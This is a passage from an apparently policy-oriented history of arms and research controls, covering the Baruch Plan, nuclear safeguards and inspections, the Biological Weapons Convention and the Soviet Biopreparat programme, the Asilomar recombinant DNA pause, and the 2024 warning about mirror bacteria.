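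General Leslie Groves, the project's head, also tried to corner the supply of uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. American troops had removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany that was about to become the Soviet zone. According to Holloway, the Soviet leaders did not know in August 1945 where their uranium would come from. A Soviet search party found 100 tons in a German town, which saved about a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in East Germany. By 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

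Groves had picked the wrong chokepoint. Uranium ore is common enough for a large state to find if it searches hard. The difficult part is turning the ore into fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The monopoly gave Washington less leverage than one might expect. Stalin did not think war was close, and he feared that Washington would use the bomb to dictate the postwar settlement. He therefore made a point of not giving way, and said publicly that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. He did not announce the Soviet test, but the United States detected it from a distance with a monitoring system that was ready only just in time, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996).

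### Information that is secret from its creation

Congress had meanwhile turned wartime secrecy into permanent law. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and in early 1946 news broke of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States. The final Act, passed in August 1946, created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power.

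Any information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whereas officials normally have to decide that a document is secret. Lawyers call such information "born classified". Quist explains that this applies even to private citizens who have never worked for the government or seen a secret document.

The rule's one famous test came in 1979, when the government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the law is constitutional. Secrecy also strained relations with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the American bomb. The 1946 Act ended nuclear cooperation between the two countries,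 and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

### The Baruch Plan

At the same time, a State Department committee was working on a plan that did not depend on secrecy. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal led its technical advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Their report appeared in March 1946.

The advisers started from the premise that building a power station and building a bomb require mostly the same steps. If states ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out what each state's engineers intended. The report instead proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every plant able to make fissile material. States would keep safer activities, such as research with small reactors. Inspection would then be much easier, because any private or national uranium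 plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a state that seized those on its territory would alert the others and would not be the only one with plants.

The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013), compares this to a version of today's Non-Proliferation Treaty in which no state may have the bomb. Truman and his more hawkish advisers were unenthusiastic about the report, but after it was leaked and officially published, the world took it for American policy.

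Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept international ownership and added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs in the last stage, once the controls were working.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order on behalf of the Soviet Union. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and they would discuss controls afterwards. His proposal also kept the veto. The Soviet Union was unwilling to open its territory and abandon its programme while the United States still had bombs, as Baruch's timetable required, and the United States was unwilling to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

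In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Scholars disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports several explanations. Zaidi and Dafoe point to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The United States did little to correct that impression. On 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the US Navy and Army exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll with Soviet observers watching.

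Baruch's ban on the veto was probably not decisive, though it is often blamed for the plan's failure. Peierls, following Holloway's research, writes that Stalin would have rejected the plan even with a veto, because he suspected that any international control was a device to preserve the American monopoly. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, almost ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Holloway says Moscow and Washington held no substantive talks about the bomb in those months. He began his research believing, like Bohr, that an early approach to Stalin might have led to cooperation, but he gave up that belief. He still thinks there would have been less bitterness if Truman had spoken more frankly in July 1945. Better terms might have improved relations, but it is hard to see which terms would have stopped the Soviet bomb.

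### The treaty's bargain

States eventually built a much more modest system than the Baruch Plan had proposed. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. Countries kept their own reactors and uranium plants, and the agency inspected them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice.

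The bargain is openly unequal. Boudreaux and colleagues (also summarised by Hatz) argue that it became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear powers. In 1946, by contrast, only one side had anything to lose from the bomb's spread.

Enforcement is weak where Baruch wanted it to be strong. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the enforcement process. Inspectors report to the agency's 35-member board. Countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the seats, and the general conference elects the other 22. The board can refer a violator to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The agency can do neither, and any of the Council's five permanent members, which are also the five countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, can veto action.

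### How inspectors count uranium and plutonium

The inspection system is possible because a bomb needs kilograms of a material that is very hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the fissile kind, uranium-235, and a state must raise that share in an enrichment plant. Plutonium comes from reactors, and extracting it from used fuel takes another specialised plant. Fuchs could carry a design out of Los Alamos on paper, but plutonium can't be copied, and instruments can weigh it and detect its radiation.

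Inspectors therefore work much like auditors. They measure nuclear material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. They aim to detect the disappearance of such an amount within a set time, which depends on how much work remains before the material is ready for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Traditional detection goal |
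|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, already separated from used fuel | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium still in used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium, as in most power stations | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Each plant keeps accounts, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements:

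material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material should be zero. It hardly ever is in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. This matters little at a small site, but at a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, accounts accurate to within 1% leave an uncertainty of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors make up for this with cameras and tamper-proof seals, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits. If there is a gap in that record, they have to count the material again. Some analysts also consider the "significant quantities", the amounts of material assumed to be enough for a bomb, too high, since a skilled designer can manage with less.

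### Suppliers and secret plants

In 1974 India exposed a large gap in nuclear controls by exploding a device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States its heavy water, on the understanding that they would be used peacefully. India called the test a peaceful explosion. The test did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had never joined.

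The main exporters responded to India's nuclear test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agree on lists of reactors, enrichment equipment, materials and related goods, and sell the most sensitive ones only if the buyer accepts inspections. Since 1992 they have required inspections of all the buyer's nuclear activities, not just those that use the imported item. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from the requirement that all its nuclear activities be open to inspection.

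A determined middleman can also get around supplier controls. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had worked for a Dutch company with access to enrichment technology. He helped Pakistan build its own enrichment plants, then sold equipment and designs to Libya, Iran and North Korea. His network had parts made in countries that few export officials were watching, including Malaysia.

Inspections could fail, as they did in Iraq. Iraq was a treaty member in good standing, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it at the same nuclear complex they had been visiting. Their accounts of the declared material had been correct, but they had no authority to look for anything else and were not in the habit of doing so.

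In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and must let inspectors into more places at short notice. Inspectors can swab these places for traces of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away. But the Protocol is voluntary, and a state that wants to hide something has an obvious reason to refuse it.

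### How many states have the bomb

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil.

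This result is striking, but Kennedy's figure was a warning from a president who wanted support for a test ban, and it is little evidence of how many of those countries would have built the bomb. Membership of the treaty doesn't settle the matter either, since countries with no interest in the bomb had the least reason to stay out. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

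Alliances explain much of why more countries did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had the industry to do so but relied on American protection. South Korea started a weapons programme in the early 1970s and was buying a plutonium plant from France, but cancelled the purchase after Washington made clear that it would put the alliance at risk. Cost and difficulty stopped others. Libya spent decades and a great deal of money without getting close. Attitudes also changed. In the 1950s Swedish officers could discuss an atomic bomb as the natural next weapon for a modern army, whereas a democratic government proposing one today would have to defend making its country an outcast.

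These explanations overlap with the treaty more than they compete with it. An American threat to South Korea worked better when Washington could learn what South Korea was building, which inspections and supplier lists helped it do. The treaty also gave each state some assurance that its neighbours weren't building bombs, without which it might have built one as a precaution. Probably the alliances did most to remove the wish for a bomb, and the controls on fissile material made building one slower and harder to hide. No combination of these measures stopped a government that was willing to accept almost any consequences, as North Korea's was.

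### Iran and the end of New START

Iran is now the hardest case for inspectors. In 2002, an opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear work that the IAEA had not found. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limits and extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, while the IAEA was still confirming Iran's compliance, and that Iran later complied less as American sanctions grew.

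In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Iran has not said what became of its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's last estimate before the bombing was about 441 kg at up to 60% uranium-235, which contains some 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, and in the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

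Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Enrichment plants can be small enough to fit in a tunnel, so the scarcity of fissile material helps inspectors much less once they have lost track of both the stock and the centrifuges.

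Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replies that this blames the victim for the aggressor's acts, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Press TV, which is Iranian state media. Nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran has an evident motive to hide its uranium whether or not it wants a bomb, because its enemies can find any site it opens to inspectors. The bombing did far more damage to the plants than inspections ever could, but it also stopped inspectors from keeping count of the uranium.

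Controls on the largest arsenals have also weakened. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, although both governments said they would keep to the limits. The treaty was the last binding cap on the two arsenals, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Each country can still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile.

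## The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme that broke it

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons that spread disease or use toxins, the poisons that living things make. Nearly every state has joined it, but unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and secretly broke it for almost twenty years.

### Why the United States gave up its weapons

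The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. President Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969, citing their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" (*Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). He limited American work to defence, such as immunisation, and added toxins to the ban in February 1970.

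Nixon's advisers had other reasons for giving up biological weapons. A disease takes days to act and its spread depends on the weather, so a commander could hardly plan a battle around it. The United States could also deter attacks with nuclear weapons, which most countries lacked. Biological weapons were much cheaper, and by perfecting them the United States would have shown poorer states how to threaten it. The public was also hostile to chemical and biological weapons after the United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and thousands of sheep died near a nerve gas test site in Utah.

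The American weapons did work. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the American programme, says the programme had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years, just when Nixon ended it. But a weapon can do well in trials and still add little to the power of a state that has nuclear missiles.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed in 1968 that states deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and it wanted international investigation of suspected breaches. In 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to a separate treaty, but only without the verification provisions, and Britain and the United States accepted this condition. The concession seemed small to the American government, which had already given up the weapons. Nixon had also said that American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes.

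*Ban on Biological Weapons* (Muskie, 1971) reprints the draft that the two superpowers then presented. Under this draft, a state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council and was supposed to supply the evidence itself. The final treaty kept this procedure, even though the Soviet Union could veto any Council action. No state used the procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

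The treaty's central rule forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The treaty does not list forbidden organisms. Specialists call the treaty's purpose-based test the general purpose criterion, and CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the test's great advantage is that it covers even undiscovered pathogens.

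The same rule is very hard to verify. A vaccine plant can have legitimate uses for both anthrax bacteria and a large fermentation tank. To prove a violation, an inspector would have to show what the staff intended, or that they held more than their work required. Even the quantity is weak evidence, because bacteria multiply. Nuclear accounting works because a stock of plutonium cannot grow, so a missing kilogram is a sign that some may have been diverted.

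Defensive research makes the treaty harder to verify, since scientists may need a dangerous organism to test a vaccine against it. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible. The best evidence of a programme's purpose is usually in documents and people's memories, and in the Soviet case it came from defectors.

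### Biopreparat

The Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat in 1973–74, after signing the convention. Officially, it was a civilian organisation that made drugs and vaccines. It did make them, which gave it an innocent reason to own fermentation plants and employ microbiologists, but its main purpose was to develop weapons for the military.

Ken Alibek, who later became Biopreparat's deputy head, estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people and that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000. These figures come from a single defector, but later historians agree that no other country ever had a biological weapons programme nearly as large. Biopreparat had some 40 sites, including a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that it kept ready for wartime production. A country with such a plant in reserve does not need a large peacetime stockpile, so there is less for inspectors to find.

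Most of the organisms used in biological weapons occur in nature, and the equipment is much like a drug company's. The Soviet Union still needed thousands of specialists and many years to turn the organisms into weapons, which suggests that expertise was harder to acquire than the materials.

Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having ended their own programme. The Soviet programme gave Moscow little leverage in peacetime, because a government cannot openly threaten others with a weapon it denies having. It could have mattered only in a major war, in which both sides would also have had nuclear weapons.

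### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the secret police took away hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid notes and tissue samples showing that the victims had breathed in the bacteria.

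When the United States asked in 1980 about the anthrax outbreak, the Soviet government admitted the epidemic but still blamed it on meat. States then gave up trying to set up a committee to investigate, according to EUNPDC's *The norm against biological weapons*. People do catch anthrax from meat, and the explanation seemed plausible even to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to renounce biological weapons.

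Meselson later led the team that disproved the bad-meat explanation. In 1992 and 1993 he and his colleagues interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 km away. Bad meat would not have produced a pattern that matched the wind direction. A team with the right to interview the families in 1979 could have drawn the same map.

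### The defectors and Russia's admission

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a trip to Paris. His account convinced Britain and the United States that the programme was far larger than they had thought. They protested privately to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, because they did not want to embarrass him in public.

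British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts kept them out of some areas and gave false explanations for others. The visitors left convinced that the work was for weapons, but without conclusive proof. In December a Soviet team that included Alibek toured former American weapons sites, and he concluded from the abandoned and converted buildings that the American programme really had ended. He left for the United States in 1992.

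President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in May 1992 that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He also ordered an end to offensive research, and in September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States on further visits. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s before foreign experts had seen the main military laboratories. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that there was an offensive programme. The US State Department concluded in 2024 that Russia still had one, which Moscow denies.

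Tucker, in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, blames the lack of enforcement for the treaty's failure to prevent such violations. Inspectors would have made the Soviet programme harder to run, but they might not have stopped it, since the 1991 visitors could prove little even after a defector had told them where to look.

### The protocol of 2001

Between 1994 and 2001 the member states tried to add the missing inspections in a legally binding protocol. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, produced a complete draft in spring 2001. It would have created a permanent organisation with its own inspectors and several procedures:

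- Each state would declare its biological defence programmes every year, along with certain high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and other relevant sites.
- Inspectors would visit some of the declared sites, chosen at random. They would give notice, and the hosts could restrict what they saw.
- If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, other states could ask for an explanation, and a visit might follow.
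- A state could request an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak, subject to control by the organisation's executive council.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Donald Mahley, its chief negotiator, argued that the protocol would not make violations easier to detect or increase confidence in compliance, and that it would endanger national security and confidential business information. A cheating state could declare its legitimate laboratories, hide the others and pass inspection. Visits to American drug plants, meanwhile, might reveal a good deal about valuable production processes. The United States had the most to lose from such disclosures because it had the largest biotechnology industry.

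Answering these two objections would require opposite changes to the draft, because inspectors with more freedom to search would catch more violations but see more trade secrets. The government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed classified American defence projects that other countries might have taken for weapons work, including a small plant built to learn what a terrorist could make.

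Supporters replied that inspections can be useful without catching every violator. Once a state must declare its sites, an undeclared site is itself a violation, so nobody has to prove what its staff intended. A violator using a declared site would have to keep its cover story consistent through repeated visits. Hosts could protect trade secrets by covering equipment and limiting access, as chemical companies already did. Dando and Whitby (2025) still think any effective convention would probably be based on declarations, visits and inspections.

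The best evidence that inspectors can find a biological programme comes from Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk. It denied having put them into weapons, and admitted this only in August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected. But those inspectors had import records, years of access and powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country. The 2001 draft would have provided none of these. The American objection was therefore strong against brief random visits and weaker against investigations of a particular suspicion, but the United States rejected the whole draft and so lost both.

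### The AI proposal and the talks in 2026

The US position seemed to change in September 2025. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

The proposal had very little substance. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the government published no plan. At an American event in Geneva that December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states to complete their voluntary annual reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He returned to verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI.

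AI could also search scientific papers, purchases and satellite images for evidence that conflicts with a country's statements. But the convention doesn't require states to hand over the data such a system would need, and lawful and unlawful work can leave very similar records. Fluegel found both enthusiasm and scepticism among specialists, but none expected AI to solve the problem alone.

A working group that the member states created in 2022 has been drafting ways to strengthen the convention. By February 2026 its members had agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up another group to discuss verification. But the United States wanted verification to cover only the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons, while other delegations wanted to include more of the treaty, such as the promise to share peaceful technology.

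CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August the United States also questioned wording about legally binding measures. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that states remained divided over export controls, which some see as a safeguard and others as an obstacle to peaceful science. By the end of August, delegations had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the report's text. But decisions require consensus, so a single state can block the rest, and both Russia and Iran had raised objections. The group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, and even if it succeeds, states will have agreed only to continue discussing verification.

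### How chemical weapons inspections compare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses a similar test of purpose but adds lists of chemicals. States must declare their weapons and any industrial plants that handle the listed chemicals above certain amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons checks these declarations through routine inspections. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state, although none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

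Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors verified that all of it was destroyed, and the United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023. An army needs chemical weapons by the tonne, and their ingredients pass through factories that keep records, so inspectors can check the quantities.

Inspectors can verify the destruction only of weapons they know about. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which an international operation removed and destroyed. Investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Wasil and colleagues note that the other members responded by suspending some of Syria's rights under the treaty. The inspectors gained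 much better access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. They had exposed the violation but could not stop it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could expose a violation.

### Why so few states built biological weapons

CBW Events points out that biological weapons never became widespread, though many people had feared they would, and gives the convention much of the credit. On this view, the treaty is why no government will now admit to wanting a weapon that major powers once developed openly. Even the Soviet Union hid its programme and lied about Sverdlovsk, which it would have had less reason to do without the ban.

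The other explanation is that most armies had little use for biological weapons, which act slowly, may infect the attacker's own side and invite retaliation. Nixon could therefore renounce them without giving up much, and other states could promise not to have weapons they didn't want.

The Soviet programme is evidence against both explanations in their simple form. Soviet leaders thought the weapons were worth the labour of tens of thousands of people, so the weapons were not useless to everyone, and signing the convention did not stop the programme. Low military value probably explains the American decision better, since Nixon acted before the convention existed. The convention's influence is easier to see afterwards, when any government that wanted to restart a programme had to do so in secret and risk exposure, though nobody knows how many would have tried without it.

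Why states abstained matters because biotechnology could make biological weapons easier to produce and their effects more predictable. If states abstained mainly because the weapons were unreliable, each such improvement removes a reason for restraint, and the treaty has no inspectors to make up for it. If they abstained mainly because they accepted the rule, such improvements are less dangerous in themselves, but each state needs more assurance that its rivals aren't cheating. Alibek's colleagues had no such assurance and believed that their rivals were cheating.

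Neither explanation applies to a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, then attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. The convention requires governments to ban such work on their territory, but the cult's biological programme failed mainly because its members lacked the skill.

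## Research halts by scientists: recombinant DNA and mirror life

In 1974 biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms that had just begun to work. Fifty years later, another group of scientists asked that nobody build "mirror life", a kind of organism that does not yet exist. Both halts applied to the research itself, whereas Szilard's 1939 plan would only have delayed the publication of results.

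### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread tumour genes among people. Berg thought this unlikely, but the colleagues he consulted could not rule it out, so he postponed the experiment.

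In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a fairly simple way to get bacteria to copy foreign genes, so many laboratories would soon be able to do such work. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Its eleven signatories included Berg, Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the risks. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write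 guidelines.

### Asilomar and the guidelines

About 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Nearly all were biologists, including some from the Soviet Union. A few lawyers spoke, and the organisers admitted journalists who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

The participants disagreed a good deal. Watson now wanted to end the pause without new rules. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" and says the scientists started on guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability.

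The participants agreed to match containment to the estimated risk. A low-risk experiment needed only ordinary good practice, while a high-risk one needed a sealed laboratory with airlocks. The biologist Sydney Brenner argued for a second barrier, bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. If one bacterium in a million escapes and one in a million of those survives, only one in a trillion does both. The participants also agreed that a few experiments were too dangerous to do.

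The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory security and three grades of weakened bacteria. Researchers could partly substitute one safeguard for the other, so most work with human genes required either the most secure laboratory or the weakest bacteria in a somewhat less secure one.

New evidence soon made the original fears look exaggerated. In 1977 specialists in gut infections concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that DNA from a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious inside these bacteria than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Decades of routine work since then have caused no known epidemic.

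### Why the halt held

Nobody is known to have broken the pause of 1974–75. Few laboratories could do the experiments it covered, and several of their heads had signed the letter. Cohen supplied his plasmid, the loop of DNA that carried foreign genes into bacteria, only to researchers who promised not to use it for the most worrying experiments. American laboratories also depended on the NIH for money. In Britain, the Medical Research Council told its own laboratories to stop.

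The pause was also easy to accept because it was short and covered only part of the field. Biologists knew that a meeting in February 1975 would reconsider it, so those who waited lost little and could expect their rivals to wait too. Joliot, by contrast, had refused Szilard's plan partly because he needed to publish first.

The rules that followed lasted much longer and were harder to keep. In 1977 a San Francisco group racing to isolate the gene for insulin used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard flew to Porton Down, a British germ warfare laboratory, because it was secure enough for work with the human insulin gene. The group's samples turned out to contain rat insulin. That summer Genentech, a small Californian company, made bacteria produce human insulin. It had assembled the gene chemically, which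 put the work outside the strictest rules, and as a private company it did not have to follow the guidelines anyway. For insulin, the rules mainly determined where scientists worked and who won the race. Tumour virus researchers lost more, because they had to wait until 1979 to copy most viral genes in ordinary laboratories.

### The public and the question of weapons

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy "in private", since they alone had imposed and lifted the pause. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, wanted technicians and other laboratory workers to have a say, because they would be the first to fall ill. Campos likewise notes that participants at Asilomar hardly discussed the people the technology would affect.

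The experience of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that the public could have taken part without wrecking the science. In July 1976 the council of the city, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments. A panel of eight residents, none of whom worked in the field, heard months of evidence. Early in 1977 the city allowed the research to continue with a few extra precautions. Congress considered laws of its own. Many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed.

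The organisers had also kept biological weapons off the agenda so that participants could concentrate on accidents. Raising them would probably have made little difference in Moscow. The Soviet Union had already founded Biopreparat, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, had persuaded the leadership that the new genetics had military uses. No Soviet guest could have admitted this with journalists in the room. But the omission shaped the rules, so Asilomar's two barriers protect against carelessness but cannot stop a scientist who intends to release the germ.

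### Left- and right-handed molecules

Louis Pasteur discovered in 1848 that some molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. Nobody knows why. Handedness matters because molecules in a cell work by fitting together, and a molecule's mirror image usually does not fit where the original does.

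A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Its parts would fit together, so it could work as well as the natural bacterium it copied. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because evolution changes organisms step by step and all these molecules would have to be reversed at once.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explain why other organisms might have trouble fighting mirror bacteria. In people and other animals, certain immune cells detect bacteria using receptors that fit common bacterial molecules but might not fit the mirror versions. The body also has to cut up an invader's proteins before it can produce some of its later defences, including many antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Bacteria often enter the blood through small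 wounds, and the immune system normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. But mirror bacteria could not use much of the food that natural bacteria live on. How much this would limit them is one of the main points in dispute.

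### The warning of December 2024

Adamala and colleagues, a group of 38 scientists from ten countries, published their article in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They thought that creating mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investments. They could not rule out lethal infections in many species of plants and animals, including people, and did not believe that drugs or safety features could contain the damage. They recommended that nobody create such an organism, and that funders not support attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence showed that it would not pose these dangers.

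The proposed ban was narrower than much of the publicity suggested. It would cover mirror organisms and a few advanced components, such as a complete mirror genome. It would not cover most research on building ordinary cells from scratch, or mirror-image drugs, which last longer in the body because enzymes cannot break them down.

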